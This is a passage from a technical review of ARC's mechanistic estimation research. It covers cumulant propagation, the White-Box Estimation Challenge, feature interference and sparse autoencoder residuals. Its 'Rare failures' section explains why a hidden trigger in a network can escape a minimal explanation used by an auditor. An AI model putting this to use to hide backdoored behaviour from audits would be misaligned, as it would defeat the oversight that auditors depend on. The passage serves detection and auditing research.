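This gives a total of 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It says that 40 bits "plausibly" meets this standard, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. Nobody measured the optimisation, so the only firm figure is an upper limit, the number of bits used to store the weights. That would be 320 if each weight takes 32 bits.

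Checking every region doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation soon becomes longer than the weights. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and believes it "more-or-less" has a full understanding. It did not reach a full understanding of a network with 432 parameters. The researchers could describe 5 of the 16 neurons and understood enough to build a better network by hand, but they could not adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy from what they had learned.

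Work on compression may give a better measure of what training contributed. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes a code in which the length of a network's encoding is the logarithm of the ratio between the total volume of weight space and the volume of weights that behave almost identically to the network's own. This length is also the surprise of choosing such weights at random, which is close to what ARC means by bits of optimisation.

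For n observations, the length grows roughly as λ log n, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In simple statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. Many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters, and the standard penalty can be too high. Urdshals and colleagues studied language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that those with larger estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. They also note that nobody knows the true coefficient for large models.

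Even an exact figure would cover everything training did to the network, so an auditor interested in one behaviour would still need to know what share of those bits went into that behaviour.

### Rare failures

A good explanation of ordinary behaviour can show what happens on inputs nobody has tried. Suppose Hilton had tested only 54 of the circuit's 256 inputs and the output had been TRUE every time. The total would be 23.4 bits with the OR gate alone and 23 bits with the full pattern, so the full pattern would already be the better explanation. It also guarantees that the other 202 outputs are TRUE.

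A separate mechanism that causes rare failures is much harder to detect. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a network fail on one input in 10 million, and an auditor sees no failures in a million runs. Including the trigger in an explanation adds the bits needed to describe it. It also adds 0.14 bits of surprise, because the explanation gave a 10% chance to a failure that didn't happen. The explanation with the lowest total of description length and surprise therefore leaves the trigger out. If that explanation puts the failure rate at 10⁻¹², adding a 20-bit description of the trigger would lower the total only after about 13 million runs on average, and by then the network would probably have failed.

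Comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation doesn't reveal that an explanation leaves out the trigger. If training used bits of optimisation to create the trigger, the total surprise allowed for a full understanding rises, so an explanation that covers only the ordinary behaviour meets the limit more easily.

ARC's proposed remedy is to build the explanation during training, so that it can record a backdoor as it forms. For estimating rare events, ARC now considers accuracy for a given amount of computation a more relevant measure than surprise.

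## Can these estimates be computed for whole networks, and do they beat running the model?

We can compare sampling with heuristic estimates by their accuracy for a given amount of computation. If a network's output has variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N, however large or complicated the network is. In recent work, ARC tries to get a lower error with the same amount of computation by using mechanistic estimates, which it deduces from the weights without treating a sample of runs as representative.

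### Two neurons, step by step

A mechanistic estimate starts with a description of the input distribution and derives a similar description for each layer in turn. Mean propagation keeps only the average of each activation. Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes

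z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

and applies a ReLU to each, giving a₁ and a₂. The second layer is a single neuron that outputs ReLU(a₁ − a₂). We want the average of that output.

The means and covariances after the matrix multiplication are easy to compute exactly. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0. The variance of z₂ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its covariance with z₁ is 0.6, because both contain x₁.

The ReLU takes more work. When its input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 0.341. For the covariance of two outputs, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a series in powers of the covariance c of the two inputs. For this example it is

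covariance of a₁ and a₂ = 0.25c + 0.0796c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

With c = 0.6, the terms are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001, which add up to 0.180. The difference a₁ − a₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322, so its standard deviation is 0.568. If we presume the difference is normal, its average after the last ReLU is 0.399 × 0.568 = 0.227.

| What the description keeps | Estimated average output |
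|---|---|
| Means | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.329 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 0.227 |
| The above and the fourth cumulant of a₁ − a₂ | 0.206 |
| Everything (the true average) | 0.178 |

Keeping only the means gives 0 because every ReLU then receives its average input, which is 0. Keeping the variances but not the covariance amounts to presuming that a₁ and a₂ are independent, although they share an input. Including the covariance corrects for this, but the estimate is still 27% too high because a₁ − a₂ is far from normally distributed. It is exactly zero on the roughly 35% of inputs where both neurons are off.

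Cumulants can describe departures from a normal distribution. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A cumulant of third or higher order measures the relation among a group of variables that remains after accounting for the smaller groups within it. It is zero if the group splits into two independent parts. Setting a cumulant to zero without calculating it therefore extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

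In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The fourth cumulant of a₁ − a₂ is positive because the difference is near zero, or far from it, more often than a normal variable with the same variance would be. Including the exact fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.206.

This example is a hard case for the method. In a wide network, each neuron adds up contributions from hundreds or thousands of others, and a sum of many weakly related terms is usually much closer to normally distributed than a difference of two. But wide networks also have many more cumulants. A layer of n neurons has about n² second-order cumulants and n³ third-order ones, and each further order multiplies the number by n.

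### Deduction and projection

The example didn't require us to presume normality until the last step. We could have kept the exact distribution of a₁ and a₂, which has a separate piece for each combination of neurons being on or off. Two neurons have four combinations, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ, and each further layer divides the pieces again.

A deduction-projection estimator avoids this growth by alternating two steps. The deduction step computes how the next operation changes the current description. The projection step replaces the result with the closest description from a fixed family small enough to store. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) counts covariance propagation as a method of this kind, with normal distributions as the family. Gabriel Wu's estimate for the network that picks the largest of ten numbers had the same form, with lists of ten values as the family.

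If the deduction step is exact, all the error comes from projection. Whatever projection discards can no longer affect the estimate, even if a later layer depends on it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate never has to lose to sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. It applies to any architecture, meaning a family of networks that differ only in their weights θ. For each architecture there should be an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation π of the network's structure, a context c and an error tolerance ε. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For every choice of weights, some explanation should let the estimator meet these conditions for every ε:

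- Its running time is at most proportional to 1/ε² times the time for one run of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output within a context.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If the estimator had to answer only one question about each network, the explanation could contain the answer, and the estimator could copy it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, the context c and the remainder x. The estimator receives a random c, which the explanation could not be tailored to, and must estimate the average output over x.

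The context needs to have more possible values than the explanation could list. In the running example, the 10,000 directions contain 10 million weights. If the context were only the choice of inactive feature, the explanation could list all 10,000 answers. If it were five of the ten active features, there would be about 8 × 10¹⁷ contexts, far too many to list. An estimator that does well on a randomly chosen context must then use something general about how the directions interfere.

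The requirement to be mechanistic is informal, because ARC has not yet formally defined the line between deductive and inductive estimates. As in the example of the thousand sevens, the estimator may count the inputs it checks but may not extrapolate from them to the rest.

ARC argues that an estimator that changes its default estimate only when given an explanation could still keep up with sampling. Its example is a Boolean circuit with 100 inputs, whose default estimate is 0.5 and whose true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. If the difference arises because gates share inputs, the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then lists those ten bits, and the estimator checks all 1,024 combinations.

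If the estimator had time for only 512 checks, it would check half the cases and guess 0.5 for the rest. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of what 512 random samples give. This gain is modest, which is why the principle requires only that the estimator match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains where a network has a lot of structure. For example, an output might require three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs.

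Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. If it holds, they say, we should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strategies each has learned, without having them play. Nobody has a general proof or anything close to one, so the evidence comes from special cases.

ARC's earliest successful case was an intersection of random half-spaces, where the goal is to estimate how often a random vector has a non-negative dot product with all of k random directions. ARC's algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and processes one direction at a time. For each direction, it multiplies the current function by another that is 1 where the dot product is non-negative and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial. The average of the last polynomial is the estimate. According to ARC, this matches sampling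 in accuracy and running time, averaged over random directions. ARC has since extended the approach to other averages of random products, including the share of inputs that satisfy a random list of clauses and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. It had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Wide networks with random weights

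Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation to estimate the average of each output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before. All layers have the same width n. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, a standard way to initialise a network before training, and the inputs are also normally distributed.

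The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates an average over inputs only. The researchers average over networks only when they measure the algorithm's error. Their result therefore differs from the theorem by Li and colleagues about random feature directions, which gives probabilities over the choice of directions as well. But the guarantee covers the average error over random networks, so the error on an individual network could be larger.

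One run of the network takes about n² operations at a fixed depth, and the output has a variance of about 1. Sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². The best version of cumulant propagation provably takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times less.

The saving already appears when the algorithm tracks only covariances. In a network of width n, passing the n² covariances through a layer takes about n³ operations, as many as running n inputs through it. Sampling n inputs gives a squared error of about 1/n, while propagating covariances gives about 1/n². At a width of 1,000 that is a thousandfold difference, leaving aside constant factors and depth. The algorithm can be made more accurate by tracking higher-order cumulants, and if it tracks them up to order K, the squared error falls as 1/nᴷ.

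The proof assumes that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², that the depth stays fixed as the width grows, and that the activation functions are polynomials. Wu and colleagues expect the last assumption to be unnecessary, and their experiments use ReLUs.

The 2022 version of cumulant propagation would not have achieved this. In the two-neuron example, the first two terms of the series give 99% of the covariance, but using them to calculate a variance, by setting c = 1, gives 0.330 instead of 0.341. In a wide random network, the covariance of two different neurons is typically only about 1/√n, so the error from truncating the series shrinks as n grows, but the error in the variances does not. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances, and the higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, separately. When they left that calculation out, making the network wider no longer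 reduced the error.

The algorithm was tested on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with the true averages measured from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples per network. Compute was counted in floating-point operations, which are individual additions and multiplications. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a common improvement that spreads the sampled inputs more evenly than chance would, reduced sampling's error by a factor of at most about ten.

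To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding the threshold, much like the rate of false readings in the running example. When it tracked cumulants up to third order, the algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Estimating the probability from that many runs is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700.

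The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. Sampling would need about six million runs to match this accuracy, which would take over a thousand times as many operations. The algorithm continued to beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the level at which sampling fails. For an auditor, this is stronger evidence than the result on averages because it concerns the kind of event that sampling misses.

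### Running time and depth

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, despite the hundredfold saving in operations, the algorithm often takes longer than sampling on a real computer. Almost all of its operations are in matrix multiplications, but it spends most of its running time on the few others, which nobody has optimised. This seems fixable with better engineering.

Depth is a harder problem. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and the constant depends only on K. If so, a network twice as deep would have to be twice as wide to keep the same bound. Their theorem guarantees that cumulant propagation beats sampling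 at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, but doesn't give the width required. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming competitions, invited the public to improve on these methods. Entrants to the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates, by any method, the average activation of every neuron in its last layer. ARC wrote at the outset that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

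AIcrowd scores an entry by its squared error on the last layer, multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget it used. The fraction has a floor, originally 0.5, so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little compute. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its answer with zeros. The reference answers come from a very large number of sampled runs, and the final ranking uses new networks that entrants have not seen.

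| Stage | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' main test | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Challenge warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced the first prize round, which opened on 18 June with $50,000 in prizes. The compute budget for each network allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. Phase 2 uses larger networks, and its budget allows about the same number of runs.

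Henry (2026), an entrant, writes in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* that sampling methods won Phase 1 on raw accuracy. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* largely confirms this, reporting that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". It adds that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make cumulant propagation more competitive. At that point AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on private networks. Phase 2 offers another $100,000 in prizes and accepts entries until 17 October 2026. As of early October, neither phase has an announced winner.

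The provisional scores should be treated with some caution. AIcrowd graded Phase 1 entries on 50 public and 50 private networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out that one entry used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but exactly the same amount on every private one, which would be unlikely unless its maker had tuned it to the public set.

"Variations of sampling" can do much better than running the network on random inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs, chosen without using any network's weights. Averaging over this set gives the exact answer for any polynomial of degree up to five. Combined with a faster way of multiplying matrices, this method scored 4.2 times better than the plain-sampling reference.

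Henry found that ARC's own code for covariance propagation, the existing mechanistic method, had an average squared error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ on 40 of the challenge networks at this depth, about 39 times that of his sampling entry. A poor result is unsurprising, because the conjectured error bound with K = 2 is 64 times higher for the Phase 1 networks than for the four-layer networks on which ARC reported its savings. By that formula, Phase 2 returns to the more favourable ratio, although AIcrowd still expects 16 layers to be difficult.

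Nearly all of the method's error after 32 layers came from small errors carried from layer to layer, rather than from covariances holding too little information. Henry tested this by giving the method the true means and covariances at one layer and using it to estimate the means at the next. At the last layer, the squared error of that single step was 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, below the total for his sampling entry. When the method ran from the beginning on its own estimates, its error was 52 times larger.

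He then replaced one part of the description at every layer with its true value. Using the true means almost eliminated the excess error, but using the true covariances increased the final error by about two-thirds, because errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means. Accurate information can therefore make a heuristic estimate worse even when nobody has selected it to mislead. To fix this, Henry fitted small corrections to the errors the method makes as it runs. The corrected version, which also uses 4,096 sampled runs, reduced the squared error about eightfold but still did much worse than sampling.

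Henry's write-up has not been peer reviewed, and he discloses that an AI model proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text under his direction. He traces nearly all his figures to named scripts. His account of why the method fails is more detailed than anything the organisers have published about Phase 1.

In Phase 1, entrants had more success improving sampling than replacing it on random networks 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide. This doesn't rule out a better mechanistic method, because the round lasted only weeks and entrants were free to pursue whatever raised their score. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for ideas, with a preference for mechanistic ones, so ARC evidently did not expect the leaderboard alone to produce them. The result still counts against any claim that mechanistic estimates already beat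 sampling on random networks in general, although they do beat it on wide, shallow ones.

### Trained language models

The best comparison so far on trained networks, by Wu and Hilton, also favours a form of sampling. They studied how often very small transformers predict a given target word, and compared plain sampling with importance sampling and activation extrapolation.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the rare output common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. If an output occurs once in ten million inputs originally and once in ten under the new distribution, the inputs that produce it will have an average weight of about one in a million. Wu and Hilton chose the new distribution in two ways, both guided by the model's gradients,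 which indicate how changing the input would affect the target's score. One method shifts the probabilities at each position in the text separately, and the other moves from one input to another by changing one word fragment at a time.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its final activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The simpler of its two versions fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the final activation vector into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair any observed value of one part with any observed value of the other, so 65,536 runs provide about four billion combinations.

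Activation extrapolation and importance sampling both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. The experiments fairly tested activation extrapolation as a simple use of the presumption of independence on trained models. However, neither version of it followed the calculation through the layers or used an explanation of the model, so the results are only weak evidence about how well a fuller mechanistic estimate could do. Importance sampling also has a weakness that these experiments were not designed to expose. If its search finds no inputs that cause the rare output, its estimate will be close to zero whatever the true probability is.

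### Why random weights are easier

Nobody has yet extended the success on random MLPs to trained networks of any size. The algorithm relies on high-order cumulants being small enough to ignore, which is true on average when the weights are random, but training can make particular cumulants large.

Suppose a network represents ten features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. Nine are independent and the tenth is the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every joint cumulant of fewer than ten of them is zero. An algorithm that tracks cumulants only up to fourth order would treat all ten as independent. It would assign a probability of about one in a thousand to an impossible case, in which the first nine are +1 and the tenth is −1. A random network is very unlikely to contain such a relation, but a trained network will learn one if it helps with the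 task.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, one can train a network by adjusting its weights to improve its estimated performance, without running it on any inputs. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a small network, eight neurons wide, to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees no longer apply once the weights have moved away from their random starting values. Wu and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Fischer and others, who used covariance propagation to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

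ARC's most developed work on trained networks concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. The largest cumulants in this case may be high-order, so ordinary cumulant propagation is inadequate. ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial. The estimator receives the polynomial's coefficients as advice and obtains the mean, the variance and the higher cumulants from an infinite sum over those coefficients. When the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution.

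For deeper trained networks, ARC suspects that advice updated at every training step could identify which high-order relations to track. It has no algorithm for updating the advice and expects this part of the programme to be much harder than the work on random networks.

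## Does interference in trained networks behave like independent noise?

We can test the presumption of independence on a trained network. If it holds, the overlap between two features should be unrelated to how often they occur together. Whatever an explanation leaves out should affect the output about as much as a random vector of the same size. And on the inputs that matter to the auditor, the many small disturbances should not add up in the same direction.

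### Overlaps and co-occurrence

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies overlaps where the true features are known. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. A small network called an autoencoder compresses this record into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it with a ReLU. Every word is a feature, and its direction can be read from the weights. One version has 1,000 dimensions, so it is the same size as the running example.

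The overlaps depended on the text. With 200 dimensions, the words clustered by meaning into groups such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training penalised large weights, a common practice called weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed roughly the same way as "December".

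Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Suppose two features always occur together at equal strength. A network can give both the same direction, with length 1/√2 instead of 1. Each feature then supplies half of its own reading and the other supplies the rest, so both readings are correct. This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If every direction has length 1, the squared weights add up to the number of features, which is 10,000 in the running example. Projecting the data onto the 1,000 directions in which they vary most reduces that total to 1,000, so weight decay favours this solution.

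Real features only sometimes occur together. "December" also raises the reading of "Christmas" in passages that don't mention Christmas, and the network has to remove the excess with a negative bias or negative overlaps from other words. In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 between overlaps made false readings about 500 times as common. In a trained network, correlation could instead make them rarer. If the features vary together in a simple enough pattern, training can arrange the overlaps so that interference on absent features vanishes.

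Other experiments produced different arrangements. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence in its favour. When the inputs for two classes tended to be active together, training put the two directions at right angles. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, describes a network with two sets of features that are never active at the same time. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were strongly negative. A negative overlap between features that never occur together adds little error, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero.

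Another test is to retrain a network from a different random start. If the overlaps are random, those in one run should be unrelated to those in the next. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets with 10 to 200 classes, compared the overlaps between class directions across five runs, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between runs. For example, "cat" was relatively close to "dog" in every run. But in their small synthetic networks, uncorrelated inputs led to very different arrangements between runs. The structure in the overlaps therefore seems to come mostly from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues likewise describe interference as unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated.

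### Interference weights

The Anthropic note is mainly about a related problem with weights. To understand a whole network, a researcher wants to know how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. We can calculate this by following the path from one feature's direction, through the weights, to the other feature's reading. Because features share dimensions, the result is almost never zero, even for two unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call these accidental connections interference weights.

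Suppose a layer in the running example only has to pass on each of its 10,000 features unchanged. The connection from each feature to itself is useful and has a weight of 1. The other 99,990,000 connections serve no purpose, and their weights are just the overlaps between features, typically 0.032 in size.

Olah and colleagues trained a toy network of this kind twice, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs. The interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other, as independent noise would be.

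They had stopped training early, though, because the result looked more like what Anthropic had seen in a small language model. With full training, the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the two runs. In one fully trained toy network, the angles between features were those of a pentagon. In another, where each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs, the interference weights had a ceiling.

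A ceiling like that could matter a lot for rare events. If training kept every overlap in the running example below 0.05, ten of them would add up to less than 0.5, and there would be no false readings. The default estimate is 2.9 in 10 million.

It would be convenient if interference weights were always small, because researchers could then ignore small weights. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and accidental weights overlapped in size. Anthropic had seen the same thing in a real one-layer language model. Olah and colleagues therefore consider two stricter ways to tell them apart:

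- Give every feature its own dimension, continue training, and count whatever training removes as interference.
- Delete one weight at a time and count it as useful only if performance gets worse.

Both require far more computation as the number of features grows, because the number of weights grows with its square. Anthropic works with tens of millions of features, and two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion connections between them. The note therefore tests indicators that take less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. In the toy network, these looked promising for finding the weights that contribute most to performance.

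Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as "essentially noise", because they don't help the network and often make it slightly worse. They also stress that these weights are real connections that affect what the network does. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying alignment, but they aren't fully convinced, and they ask readers to treat the note as preliminary.

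"Noise" here means that the weights have no function. It doesn't imply that they are statistically independent, since useless weights can still be correlated with each other. These weights also cause the false readings, so an auditor who wants to estimate the rate of false readings heuristically would have to include them, at least as a distribution with the right spread and correlations.

Even treating a weight as a useful part plus some noise may be too simple. Suppose a network has to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so the observed weight is not the sum of two contributions. Olah and colleagues suspect that this kind of sharing is common.

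### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers usually estimate a language model's features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a learned list. The residual is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. An auditor who used these features to explain the model would have to presume something about the residual, and the simplest presumption is that it behaves like a random vector of the same length.

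Early results in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, seemed to refute this. Replacing the activations that pass from layer to layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. If residuals were ordinary noise, the two changes should have been about equal.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) traced much of the gap to the choice of random directions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A vector drawn uniformly from all directions mostly points where activations hardly vary, and moving an activation that way has little effect on the output. The paper instead drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariances as real activations, and moved activations along the difference between the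 two vectors.

With this comparison, the residuals' effect no longer looked abnormal. In the sixth layer it nearly matched that of the random vectors, though the similarity varied considerably between layers. Differences between pairs of real activations gave almost the same results as the random vectors. The tests covered about two million word fragments.

Noise spread evenly in all directions is a poor model of the residual, but noise with the right covariances is a fairly good one. This is encouraging for heuristic estimates, because covariance propagation tracks those covariances. However, the experiment compared average effects, which Lee and Heimersheim warn may oversimplify. An auditor looking for rare failures needs to know about the few residuals that do the most damage.

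Covariances also miss some structure. The output of GPT-2 barely changes when a real activation moves a short distance, but changes quickly once it has moved further. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce these plateaus with artificial activations, made by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder. The artificial activations became more realistic when the researchers matched statistical and geometric properties of the autoencoder's features, but they still had no plateaus. Matching these properties therefore did not capture everything about how real features combine.

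### Missed features are not interference

Residuals and interference are easy to confuse. In the running example, the activation vector is exactly the sum of ten feature directions, so a complete explanation leaves no residual, but each feature's reading is still off by about 0.1 because the directions overlap. Conversely, an autoencoder that misses a hundred features will leave a large residual on the inputs where they are active, even if those features are perpendicular to all the others and so cause no interference.

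In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what residuals contain in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. They fitted linear formulas that predict the residual from the original activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested them on 97,000 others. In most layers, the formulas explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length. They explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the residual vector itself.

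The second result is weaker evidence against noise than it seems. The residual is part of the activation, so some of it would be predictable from the activation even if it were pure noise. For example, if an autoencoder reproduces nothing in a certain direction, the residual in that direction equals the activation, so a linear formula predicts it perfectly.

The result about length is harder to reconcile with noise. If the residual were independent of everything else and equally likely to point either way along any line, no linear formula could predict its squared length. The high figures mean the residual's size depends on what the activation represents. Engels and colleagues also found that large autoencoders mostly do badly on the same words as small ones.

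Engels and colleagues then split each residual into the part that the linear formula predicts and the part it doesn't. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger autoencoders reduced only the predictable part, while the unpredictable part remained a roughly constant share of the total variance. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the predictable part left less unexplained (54% against 59%) and found features that were slightly easier to interpret. They conclude that the predictable part contains more features that the original autoencoder missed.

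Those differences are modest, but *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) points the same way. For the larger Gemma model, autoencoders trained only on clinical text left smaller residuals on that text than general-purpose ones did, and those residuals were harder to predict linearly. So part of what looks like noise in a general-purpose autoencoder's residual is probably medical features it never learned.

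The unpredictable remainder does not appear to be pure noise either. It harms the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, and Engels and colleagues could predict half of its variance from the autoencoder's reconstruction. They suspect that it comes from nonlinear functions of the features, in which case adding more directions won't remove it.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the learned features are good enough for measuring overlaps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Three common designs explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as a reasonable result, but one of them found only 3 of the features. When some features were more common than others, the best design found 43% and the rest 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Shi and colleagues also report that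 autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

The errors may also be worst where interference is strongest. A theoretical analysis in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that the more features share a dimension, the more the autoencoder shrinks the values it recovers from that dimension, and that some features disappear entirely. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that the directions from separate training runs can still differ after the reconstruction error appears to have settled. An auditor who computed the overlaps between a language model's learned directions would tend to miss rare features and those with the most interference, both of which matter for rare failures.

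### Inputs chosen by an opponent

All of this can happen without anyone looking for bad inputs. Now suppose an opponent can change each of the other 9,999 features in the running example by 0.002. If the signs of the changes are random, an inactive feature's reading typically moves by about 0.006. If the opponent matches each sign to the sign of the overlap, the reading moves by 0.5, even when the overlaps are uncorrelated.

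Adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to give a wrong answer, may exploit interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the connection in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Networks that represented more features were generally more vulnerable. Conversely, training on adversarial examples made the networks represent fewer features. In the pair of networks the paper examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

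Gorton and Lewis informally compare ordinary training to reducing average interference, and adversarial training to reducing worst-case interference. The comparison explains why good average performance is weak evidence of good performance on inputs that someone has chosen.

Their evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. They could not control how much superposition it had, so they compared versions with different levels of robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions better, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But as the work on residuals shows, reconstruction error can have several other causes. They also found that a strong attack nearly tripled the number of active autoencoder features in the last stage, from 126 to 351. An attack that works through many small disturbances should have this effect, but other kinds of attack might too.

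Stevinson and colleagues made a more specific prediction. They used the overlaps in a simple network to calculate which small change would do the most to turn one answer into another. The changes that a standard attack method found were almost parallel to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes perpendicular, none of a thousand attempted attacks succeeded.

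They also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also changes its scores for horses and ships. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89, but the network was only 59% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because it left the network using only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

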